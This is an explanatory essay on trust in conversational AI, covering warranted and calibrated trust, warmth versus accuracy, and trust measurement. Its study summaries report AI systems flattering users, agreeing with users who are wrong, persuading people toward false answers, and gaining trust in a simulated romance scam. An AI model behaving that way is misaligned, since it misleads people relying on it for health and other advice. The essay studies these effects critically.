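# Warranted trust and exploited trust heuristics in conversational AI

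## Trust, trustworthiness and two ways of gaining trust

Millions of people now turn to chatbots for advice, therapy and company. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and human-computer interaction study what leads people to trust these programs, and whether that trust has much to do with how good the programs are.

Suppose a user with two chatbots on her phone wants to know whether she can take two medicines together. Assistant A has answered health questions for her before, and whenever she checked an answer against a leaflet or with her pharmacist, it was right. Its replies are plain. Assistant B is new to her. It addresses her by name, thanks her for confiding in it and tells her that she has asked a good question. After talking to either assistant, she is ready to take the medicines together on its word.

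We can't tell from the story which assistant is better. B may be excellent on drug interactions, but the user has no evidence of that, or at least none from the greeting.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To trust a system is to accept vulnerability to it because one believes it will do what one relies on it to do. This definition derives from one for trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not she can monitor or control it. Vulnerability is the most important part of this definition, because predictability alone is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and his staff keep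 bad news from him for that reason.

Some philosophers say that no one can trust a machine in this sense, only rely on it, because genuine trust requires a partner capable of good will. Ordinary speakers seem more willing to talk of trusting AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, cites a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The definition above describes the user's state of mind and does not settle the philosophical dispute.

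Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and notes that factors besides trust also affect whether people rely on a system. A system's trustworthiness is its actual capacity and disposition to do what people trust it to do.

Each of the three can occur without the others. Lee and See's review opens with accidents in which people trusted untrustworthy equipment. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Conversely, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the machines could have provided.

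People also rely on what they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues note that someone with no alternative may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts. Similarly, a user who distrusts B may follow its answer at two in the morning because no pharmacy is open. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural experiment, also reported in a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

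People can also trust without relying. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person takes a risk on someone when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, so she stops if the stakes rise enough, even if her trust hasn't changed. The user might take A's word about a cough syrup but still call the pharmacist about a blood thinner, with the same opinion of A in both cases. A researcher who counts how often people follow a chatbot's advice is therefore measuring reliance, while one who asks how much they trust it is measuring an attitude, or at least a report of one.

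### The grounds of trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes someone trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three qualities that we can also look for in an assistant. Ability is skill in a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is following principles that person finds acceptable.

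This scheme is hard to apply to machines, since it is unclear what it would mean for an autopilot to want anything. Lee and Moray proposed a version for automation in 1992, and Lee and See matched it to the original.

| Ground in a person | Version for automation | What the user would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | Does the assistant get drug interactions right? |
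| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the task | Does it work from sound sources and flag its own uncertainty? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | Did its makers mean it to inform her, or to keep her talking? |

Mayer and colleagues described how one person perceives another. Everett and colleagues stress that perceived and actual trustworthiness can differ, and that difference is the problem with assistant B. From here on, "trustworthiness" on its own means actual trustworthiness.

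The three grounds can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues describe a mentor who means well but doesn't know whom in the company to tell about what, and who does real damage to a protégé's career. B's thanks and compliments are evidence of benevolence at most, and even a user who was certain that B's makers cared about her welfare would have learned nothing about how accurate B is on pharmacology. A's record is evidence of ability, but only in the domain it covers. Mayer and colleagues consider the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete until one adds what for. If the answers the user checked were all about sleep and diet, they are weak evidence of A's accuracy on two interacting drugs.

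### Limited reasoning and its shortcuts

An ideally careful user would investigate all three grounds before accepting anything, but nobody does this. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making under limits of time, information and computing power. Under these limits, a person can't compare every option by every consequence, so she searches until she finds one that is good enough. Experts face these limits as well as careless people, so both need shortcuts. Trust is one of these shortcuts. In Lee and See's account, it guides how people use a machine that is too complex for them to understand completely.

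A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a quick answer without a full evaluation. A trust heuristic is a rule for judging trustworthiness from a trust cue, which is anything a user notices that raises or lowers her trust, such as an accuracy figure, a fluent style or a friendly greeting. Research on websites has identified many of both. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, recount a survey that asked 2,500 people what they noticed when judging whether to believe a site. They mentioned the site's appearance most often. In focus groups with 109 participants, people described relying on a familiar name, other users' ratings, or whether a second site agreed. Some of these cues are more closely related to a site's accuracy than others.

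Psychologists distinguish two ways of making such a judgement. In systematic processing, a person rigorously evaluates the content itself, while in heuristic processing she applies a rule of thumb to cues around the content. The distinction comes from Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, and Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model draws a similar one. As Liao and Sundar summarise them, both models predict that people fall back on heuristics when they lack the motivation or ability to evaluate the content carefully.

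The user relies on heuristics with both assistants. With A she applies the rule "it was right before, so it is probably right now", and with B something like "it is kind to me, so it will be careful with me". Systematic processing would mean evaluating the answer about the two medicines itself, for instance by looking up how the body breaks each of them down. Both shortcuts are excusable given bounded rationality. The difference between the two cases must therefore lie in how the cue relates to the assistant's trustworthiness, and so in whether the shortcut is sound.

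### Rapport and affective trust

B's cues all build rapport, a felt sense of mutual attention, warmth and ease that grows over a conversation. The standard analysis, Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (1990), divides rapport into mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and care) and coordination (the sense of being in step with each other). It proposes that the relative importance of these components changes as a relationship develops. Early rapport depends mainly on attention and warmth, because strangers expect some awkwardness and forgive it. Later, people expect less politeness and better coordination.

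Their paper is about people meeting face to face, but two of its remarks apply directly to chatbots. One is that a person can display attention and warmth without feeling either, and the display can still produce rapport in the other person. The other is that coordination is harder to fake, because it depends on being able to take the other's perspective. When a user first talks to a chatbot, rapport therefore depends most on the cues that are easiest to produce. The chatbot may also coordinate fairly well, since it composes every reply to fit what the user has just typed.

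Rapport can lead to trust without a track record. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995), a study of 194 managers and professionals, distinguishes trust based on beliefs about a colleague's reliability from trust based on mutual care and concern. McAllister expected trust based on care to require some trust in reliability first, since people may see kindness from a colleague with no track record as ingratiation. He argued that once trust based on care has formed, it can persist without the evidence that first supported it, and people explain away later lapses. On this theory, B should have difficulty gaining such trust because it begins with kindness. It is an empirical question whether users are as suspicious of gushing software as they would be of a gushing new colleague.

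McAllister's distinction has been very influential, but its measurement is shaky. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) reviewed 184 empirical studies in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* and concluded that measures of affect-based trust mostly capture beliefs about a relationship and little emotion. The two forms of trust also tend to rise and fall together. One earlier meta-analysis they cite put the correlation at 0.76, high enough to suggest that the questionnaires may be measuring the same thing.

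The criticism is a reason to define the terms narrowly. Affective trust rests on feelings about the other party, and cognitive trust rests on judgements of competence and reliability. B's warmth could then lead the user to trust it in more than one way. It might make her feel at ease, and the ease might carry over into trust. Or it might lead her to believe that somebody designed B with care for people like her, and to infer that its answers are careful too. That inference is weak, but she could at least examine it.

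### What changes when the machine talks

Lee and See wrote about cockpits, ships' bridges and control rooms. Their concepts also apply to chatbots, but three features of chatbots make the gap between trust and trustworthiness harder to close.

People respond socially to cues much slighter than a chatbot's speech. Lee and See mention studies in which assertive wording on a screen ("You should definitely do this") appealed to dominant users and tentative wording to submissive ones. A conversational system offers many more such cues than a paper-mill controller does, and their effect may already show in the data on trust. Everett and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust for all five categories of AI studied, but relatively less for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. This leaves more room for other influences on trust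 in chatbots and social robots, and their manner is an obvious candidate.

A mill operator can check the paper, but the user can't easily check what the assistant says about her medicines. She asks because she doesn't know the answer, and she would have had less need to ask if she could easily verify the reply. She won't learn much from the outcome either. If a combination of medicines harms one person in fifty, she will most likely feel fine after taking it and be readier to trust the assistant next time. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the results of past risks change a person's view of the other party's ability, but they correct that view only when she can interpret them accurately.

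Finally, developers can set a chatbot's manner separately from its accuracy, either by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or just by adding written instructions. But the two are not fully independent, and the best evidence suggests that making a chatbot warmer may make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone while keeping their content, and fine-tuned five language models on the result. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that one small model got worse on the knowledge test. But on four sets of questions chosen because wrong answers could do harm, error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on medical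 questions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models reached 11.9 points. Instructions to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives a medical example in a summary with the same title. When someone asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a model trained to be warm might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

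*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that one needs a neutral comparison, a model fine-tuned on the same conversations in no particular tone, to tell how much of this is due to warmth itself. Ibrahim and colleagues had already trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and those did about as well as the originals or better. This is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning on this material makes a model less accurate, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a cold, direct style might reduce errors by itself and so hide some harm from the training. The models also date from 2024. It is still safe to conclude that a developer can make an assistant much warmer without making it any more accurate, so warmth by itself is no evidence of accuracy.

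An assistant may drift towards B's manner because users reward it, even if its developers do not intend this. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that people often give higher ratings to replies that match the view they have just stated, and training a model to earn such ratings can make it less truthful.

Suppose the user trusts A and B equally, and both happen to be right about the medicines. On one view, her trust in A is still better because it is warranted, meaning that A's trustworthiness caused it and that it would fade if A got worse. But she reached it by a shortcut, which raises the questions of which shortcuts are sound and how being thanked and praised leads people to believe what they are told. If B's designers chose its manner because it raises trust, whether or not B is any good, then whether they are manipulating her depends on how manipulation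 is defined. Some definitions describe it as exploiting people's bounded rationality, but it is not obvious that friendliness does this, or that rival definitions would lead to the same conclusion. Philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction also disagree about whether anyone should design machines for people to like and trust.

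## Warranted trust as trust caused by trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust as trust caused by trustworthiness. To apply this definition, one has to know what the user trusts the assistant to do, whether the assistant can do it, and whether that ability led the user to trust it.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues treat all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a contract, by which they mean a stated or unstated expectation about what it will do. Accuracy is one such contract. They take others from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, including privacy, security and fair treatment of different groups. A system may keep one contract and break another. The user expects B to tell her correctly whether two medicines are safe together, and a perfect record of keeping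 her messages private would be irrelevant to that expectation.

A contract also includes a context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples resembling those it learned from and badly on unusual ones, although the task looks the same. Conversely, a model with a poor average may still be worth trusting in some contexts. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a two-way question correctly half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that it is right much more often about one type of case than about the rest. A user who can recognise that type can now trust the model on those cases, even though its average hasn't changed.

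Chatbot users make such distinctions too, though not always useful ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about the falsehoods that language models make up, participants often adjusted their trust to the importance of the question. One relied heavily on the accuracy of answers about everyday matters and purchases. Adjusting trust this way limits the damage from errors, but it doesn't match trust to the model's reliability on each topic, since a model could be worse at shopping advice than at pharmacology.

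A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is both able and disposed to keep it. A capable model may still give wrong answers because somebody instructed it to. A person can trust the system to keep the contract only if she sees some risk. If she already knows the answer, or a wrong one could do no harm, she has nothing to trust the system with.

### The causal condition

Trust in a contract is warranted if the system's trustworthiness to that contract caused it. Jacovi and colleagues understand causes in terms of interventions: one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Write W for the system's trustworthiness to the contract, and T(W := w) for the trust the user would have if somebody set W to the level w. Her trust is warranted if there are two levels, w₁ and w₂, for which

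T(W := w₁) ≠ T(W := w₂).

If no change in trustworthiness would make any difference to her trust, it is unwarranted.

Trust and trustworthiness can go together without one causing the other, which is why it matters that somebody *sets* the level of trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces tend to come with accurate models because a developer with a large budget can pay for both. But if somebody damaged the model and left the interface alone, the user would trust the model as much as before, so her trust was unwarranted even while the model was accurate. Jacovi and colleagues also mention a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

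A trustworthy system can therefore receive unwarranted trust, and as long as it stays trustworthy, nothing goes wrong. B may be in this position. If it is excellent on drug interactions, the user will come to no harm, but its thanks and compliments produced her trust, and they would have done so if B had been much worse. (Whether a cue that merely goes with accuracy can still support a sound shortcut is a separate question.)

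Distrust is likewise warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract caused it. Jacovi and colleagues consider such distrust useful because it lets people use an imperfect system for what it does well.

### Calibrated by luck

Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness, whatever caused the trust. Researchers often conflate calibrated trust with warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues note that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust, and Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, describe trust as warranted when the AI is trustworthy, without mentioning what caused the trust.

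A hypothetical case shows the difference between them. An update lowers an assistant's accuracy from 90% to 60%. Four people use the assistant often before and after the update, and each says what percentage of its answers they expect to be right.

| User | Expects before the update | Expects after it | Calibrated? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 60% | Both times | Yes |
| Ben | 70% | 40% | Never | Yes |
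| Carla | 90% | 90% | Only before | No |
| Dan | 75% | 75% | Never | No |

Carla expects any chatbot to be right 90% of the time. Before the update, that happened to match the assistant's accuracy, so a researcher who measured her trust only then could not have distinguished her from Ana. Ben's trust rises and falls with the assistant's accuracy but is always 20 points too low, so he rejects good answers. Ana's trust is the best of the three, but Ben, unlike Carla, will notice when the assistant gets worse.

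Warrant is also easier to test than calibration, because we only need to check whether a person's trust score changes when the system's accuracy does. Testing calibration requires putting trust and trustworthiness on the same scale, and it is unclear what accuracy would match a trust score of 5.2 out of 7.

### Two sources of warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the system really reached its answer, and that process has to match her prior idea of good reasoning. A doctor gains this trust by citing respectable studies, and the patient needn't understand them as long as she can tell that they are respectable and support what the doctor says. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree, but if she has no idea what good reasoning about the subject looks like, following it gives her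 no reason to trust it. The user's idea of good reasoning also has to be relevant to the contract. If she correctly thinks a sound answer about two medicines must consider how the body breaks each of them down, then seeing A reason this way is good evidence.

A chatbot's written explanation supports intrinsic trust only if it describes the process that produced the answer, but a language model can write a persuasive argument for an answer that somebody else picked. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had GPT-4.5 do this. On questions that participants had felt unsure about, the model persuaded them to accept false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

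Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour. It is like trusting a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with strict examinations. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in an evaluation, and they distinguish three ways to evaluate a system. An expert can examine the system and vouch for it, or people can observe how it performs in actual use. Developers can also run it on a test set, a collection of questions with known answers, which they can design to check a particular contract, such as equal performance for people of different races.

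Whichever method people use, a good result is evidence only if the evaluation is sound. The answers counted as correct must be correct, the test cases must resemble those in which the user will rely on the system, the system's task and surroundings must not have changed much since the evaluation, and the score must measure the contract itself. The last condition is hard to meet. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures that each capture a different aspect of it, and no system can satisfy them all.

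These conditions make "demonstrated reliability" hard to establish. A's record demonstrates that it is reliable on drug interactions only if the leaflets and the pharmacist were right, the earlier questions were like the new one, and the developer hasn't replaced the model since. The user must also have counted omissions as errors, because an answer can be entirely true and still leave out the interaction that matters.

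### What twenty correct answers establish

Suppose the user has checked 20 of A's answers and found all of them right. If A gets a proportion p of such questions wrong, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. A one-sided 95% bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

So a perfect record over 20 questions is compatible with an error rate of about 14%, or one answer in seven. This is an upper bound, and A may well do much better. To bring the bound down to 5%, the user would need 59 correct answers in a row, and for 1% she would need 299. If one of the 20 answers had been wrong, the bound would be about 22%.

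The calculation also assumes that she drew the 20 questions at random from the kind she now wants to ask. In practice, people check the answers that are easy to check, which are probably the ones an assistant is least likely to get wrong. If all 20 questions were about sleep and diet, the 14% doesn't apply to questions about drug interactions.

Many people have no record of a chatbot's accuracy because they never check its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with a web-search button beside it. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A browser extension that recorded the sites participants visited showed that 82 consulted sources other than AI for every question and 63 for none. The study detected no difference in how often participants checked right and wrong answers.

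The user also has to keep checking. Suppose an update reduces A's accuracy to 70% and she checks one answer in five. She will then find an error in 6% of all answers, so it will take about 17 answers on average for her to find the first one. Until then, her trust is based on A's earlier accuracy.

### The intervention test

A developer who chooses the system with the highest trust score might choose the wrong one, because a high score isn't a sign that the trust is warranted. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their trust in an unmodified assistant at 4.26 out of 5 on average, and their trust in one with an "objective" persona at 3.73. The paper suggests that the unmodified assistant's sycophancy may partly explain the difference.

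Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving its predictions, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

How much people's trust changes when the system's trustworthiness changes indicates how far that trust was warranted. The system should look the same throughout, and nobody should announce that it has changed, since otherwise the experiment would measure people's reaction to the announcement. Instead of testing the same people twice, researchers can randomly assign people to a better or worse version and compare the groups.

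Jones and colleagues did this with conversational assistants. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. They got about half right. Each then discussed four of the questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one, depending on the group. In a fifth conversation, the assistant disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

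In the third of their four experiments, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant now always argued for a falsehood. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and some did not. Others received one-line hints instead of conversations. The table gives the percentage who switched.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
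|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's accuracy had a very large effect on reliance when participants received feedback, but no significant effect when they didn't. Without feedback, participants were, if anything, slightly more willing to follow the assistant that had always been wrong. Reliance therefore passed the intervention test only when people could see whether the advice had been good. People who ask a chatbot about their medicines usually don't get that feedback.

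Those participants were somewhat sensitive to the truth. Across the first two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them in their very first conversation, they adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% if it was false. They had felt confident about these questions and probably knew enough to resist some bad arguments. But in the second experiment, which gave no feedback, this didn't make participants warier of an assistant that had always been wrong. They switched to its final answer about as often as other participants did with an assistant that had always been right (89% and 90%), although in a survey afterwards they rated theirs as wrong somewhat more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

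The 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of, partly because of a good record. By the calculation above, four correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 53%. Trust can be based on real evidence and still be far too strong, which is a reason to want it calibrated as well as warranted.

Other studies fit the idea that feedback is what matters. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed in predictive models affected their trust. In one, trust tended to rise when a system was right at least 70% of the time and to fall when it was right less often. By contrast, laypeople received no feedback in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), where they judged single medical answers by GPT-3, a model that is now very old. They gave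 a mean trustworthiness rating of 4.26 out of 5 to answers that physicians considered accurate and 4.06 to answers that physicians considered inaccurate.

### Varying warmth and accuracy together

The three-step test can show that trust responds to accuracy. To learn how a friendly manner affects that response, an experimenter needs four versions of an assistant: neutral and less accurate, neutral and more accurate, warm and less accurate, and warm and more accurate. A different group uses each version. The following mean trust scores, out of 100, are invented for illustration.

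| | 70% accurate | 95% accurate | Response to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 70 | 20 points |
| Warm | 65 | 75 | 10 points |

Warmth raises trust by 15 points in the less accurate assistant and by 5 points in the more accurate one. It also halves the effect of accuracy on trust. When accuracy improves by 25 percentage points, trust rises by 20 points in the neutral assistant but by only 10 in the warm one.

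The halved response is the more serious effect because it leaves less information about accuracy in people's trust. If warmth instead added 10 points to trust in both assistants, the better one would still lead by 20 points, and anyone who knew about the effect could subtract it or demand a higher level of trust before acting. Suppose individual scores are normally distributed around each mean with a standard deviation of 15, and we pick one user of the 95% version and one of the 70% version at random. The user of the 95% version has the higher trust score about 83% of the time if the assistants are neutral, but only 68% of the time if they are warm. A figure of 50% would mean that trust carried no information about accuracy. A uniform bonus of 10 points, or of 30, would leave the figure at 83%. The halving also means that most of the extra trust goes to the worse assistant, where it does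 the most harm.

We don't know whether real warmth has this effect, and it hasn't appeared in the closest experiments. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and low, medium or high competence in every combination. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while raising warmth from low to high increased it by 0.6, and there was no sign that either changed the effect of the other. However, they varied competence through instructions to the chatbot and did not measure its accuracy. Yazan and colleagues varied whether the answers were correct. A warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot both when it was wrong (p = .030) and when it was right (p = .057), which looks more like a uniform increase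 in agreement than a weaker response to correctness. But each participant saw both right and wrong answers and got no feedback, so we can't tell from this study whether warmth makes people slower to learn that an assistant is bad.

Warmth may not even act through trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a study with 407 participants, a chatbot argued against experts' advice on a fictional flood-defence budget. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to follow it, but its warmth had no indirect effect through trust on persuasion or reliance.

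A proper two-by-two experiment on warmth and accuracy would have to give people feedback, because without it they may not respond to accuracy at all, which would leave no response for warmth to reduce. It would also have to keep warmth from changing accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them err more, so the experimenter should measure the accuracy of all four versions rather than assume it. *The Decision to Verify* avoided this problem by having the warm chatbot rephrase the neutral answers, with "Amazing question!" at the top.

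### What trust questionnaires measure

The intervention test depends on how well trust is measured, and the measure is nearly always a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues examined the one that AI researchers use most, a list of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that behaved well or badly, and found that a single scale fitted the answers poorly. Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted better, though not well by every measure of fit. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had reported about −0.95.

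They recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, because a middling score on a single scale can mean that a person has good reasons both to trust and to distrust a system, or that she knows nothing about it. They acknowledge a more mundane possible explanation, which is that people sometimes misread negatively worded statements, and all the distrust statements are negative.

The trust score did respond to trustworthiness, averaging 4.57 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. But the bad chatbot said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000, so the result shows only that the questionnaire can register errors everybody notices. It doesn't show how the questionnaire performs when a mistake about two medicines looks exactly like a correct answer. Viewers also rated the risk in the good chatbot's video at only 8 out of 100. Jacovi and colleagues treat risk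 as a precondition for trust, so by their standard viewers had little to trust the chatbot with.

Newer questionnaires try to separate kinds of trust, with mixed success. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) presents one with an affective and a cognitive part. As evidence that the parts differ, it reports that only one of them correlated with cognitive flexibility, but that correlation was just 0.07. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a questionnaire based on Mayer and colleagues' three components of trustworthiness, which are ability, benevolence and integrity. Respondents apparently judged an AI's ability separately from the other two, but their scores for benevolence and integrity had an estimated correlation of 0.97, so the researchers had to merge them.

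### Degrees of warrant

Jacovi and colleagues' wording treats trust in a given contract as either warranted or not. Taken literally, it makes it too easy for trust to count as warranted. If B started answering every question with random letters, the user would stop trusting it, however charmingly it greeted her. Her trust therefore counts as warranted, because some possible change in B's capacity would change it. The wording requires only that trust change, not that it change in the right direction, so it would even cover a user who trusted an assistant more as it got worse.

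Both problems disappear if we treat warrant as a matter of degree, as their own test already does by looking at the size of the change. We then ask how much trust changes with trustworthiness over a realistic range, such as from 70% to 95% accuracy. In the invented figures, trust rises by 0.8 points for each percentage point of accuracy in the neutral assistant and by 0.4 in the warm one, so trust in the warm one is less warranted. We can't infer from this that half of a particular user's 65 points are warranted. Accuracy and warmth produce her trust jointly, and when the effect of one depends on the other, there is no single correct way to divide the total between them.

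Trust can also cover several contracts and be warranted for only some of them. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones. His trust in it for simple documents may be fully warranted, while someone else's trust in it for a 400-page book is not.

### Trust without stated evidence

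Suppose the user has forgotten the 20 answers she checked and can only say that A "has always been good". Her trust is still warranted, because if A had been unreliable, she would have found errors and trusted it less. The same is true if she never checked anything and relies on her pharmacist, who tested A thoroughly and would not have recommended it if it were unreliable. A causal definition requires that A's trustworthiness produce her trust, which it can do even if she has forgotten the checks or never saw the tests.

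Trust in A also isn't warranted just because someone has good evidence for it. She can recite A's good record to her friends but trust A because of its soothing tone, in which case she would still trust it if the record were bad.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a justified belief needs only the right kind of origin or whether the believer must have access to her reasons. Under the causal definition, warranted trust needs only the right kind of origin. But a user who can't say why she trusts A may be unable to tell whether her trust is warranted. She is also badly placed to notice when a question falls outside her evidence, whereas someone who remembers that she checked A's answers only on sleep and diet can see that a question about two drugs is a new one. So we might reasonably want people to know their evidence, even if their trust can be warranted without that knowledge.

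### When the contract is about goodwill

B's user may be relying on something other than accuracy. Perhaps she trusts B to care about her, or at least to put her interests first. Jacovi and colleagues' definition doesn't apply to this directly. In their view an AI has no intentions of its own, and the developer's intentions show up only in which contracts the system can keep. Trust in the developer is trust between people, and they consider it ill-defined whether such trust is warranted in their sense. (Others dispute whether anyone can trust a machine to have goodwill in the first place.)

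One way around this is to replace goodwill with behaviour that would express it. The user might expect B to contradict her when she is wrong, to send her to a doctor even if that ends the conversation, and not to recommend products it is paid to mention. A system can keep or break contracts like these, so an experimenter can test them by altering B to serve its developer at the user's expense, leaving its tone unchanged, and seeing whether trust falls.

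A contract can be about warmth itself. If the user wants only pleasant company from B, she is counting on its friendliness, and trust that comes from that friendliness is warranted. The problem arises when trusting B as company leads her to trust what it says about pharmacology, or to trust it to protect her interests.

Some evidence suggests that people make this move. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic model had more confidence in its capability and also in its morals and integrity, although it had only agreed with them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a simulated romance scam in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, not knowing that one was a language model. Both partners followed the same instructions to gain the participants'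 trust and then ask them to install an app. Participants trusted the language model significantly more.

Feedback may also help people less in judging an assistant's goodwill than in judging its accuracy. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback learned that the always-wrong assistant's answers were bad, but not whether it was working against them. When asked why it had been wrong, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the assistant had instructions to mislead them.

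## When a shortcut to trust is sound

The user trusted A because it had been right before, and she trusted B because it was kind to her. Whether either shortcut is sound depends on where she uses it, and psychologists have a way to measure how sound a shortcut is in a given setting.

### Rules that fit their surroundings

Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are a person's computing power and the structure of her task. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complain that most research on human inference looked only at the person's limits, so "bounded rationality" came to mean almost the same as bias. On their view, now known as ecological rationality, a rule of thumb is reasonable if it fits the environment where someone uses it, even if it ignores most of the available information.

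Gigerenzer and Goldstein's test question is which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know might use as a cue whether either city has a football team in the top national league. A cue's ecological validity is the share of cases in which it is right, among those where it gives an answer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. In pairs where only one city had a team, that city was larger 87% of the time. Whether a city had been in East Germany had a validity of 51%, barely better than chance.

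A useful cue must also distinguish between the options. The national capital is always the larger city in a pair, so the capital cue has a validity of 100%. But there is only one capital, so the cue applies to only 2% of pairs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this percentage the cue's discrimination rate. If every city had a football team, the football cue would have a discrimination rate of zero, because having a team would not distinguish one city from another.

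Take The Best is a simple rule for judging which of two cities is larger. If a person has heard of only one of them, she picks that one. If she has heard of both, she considers the most valid cue she knows and decides on that cue alone if it separates them. Otherwise she tries the next cue, and she guesses if she runs out. She never weighs one cue against another. In a computer simulation of people with different gaps in their knowledge, this rule was at least as accurate as five methods that combine all the cues, including multiple regression, a standard statistical technique for weighting several predictors. The simulated people did best when they had never heard of some of the cities, because an unfamiliar city is usually smaller.

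The simulation shows that a good rule can leave out most of the evidence, though it was about city sizes and doesn't show which trust heuristics work for chatbots. B's user ignored pharmacology, but that alone doesn't make the user's rule a bad one. To show that it is bad, we would have to show that kindness has low validity as a cue to accuracy, or that it fails to separate good assistants from bad ones.

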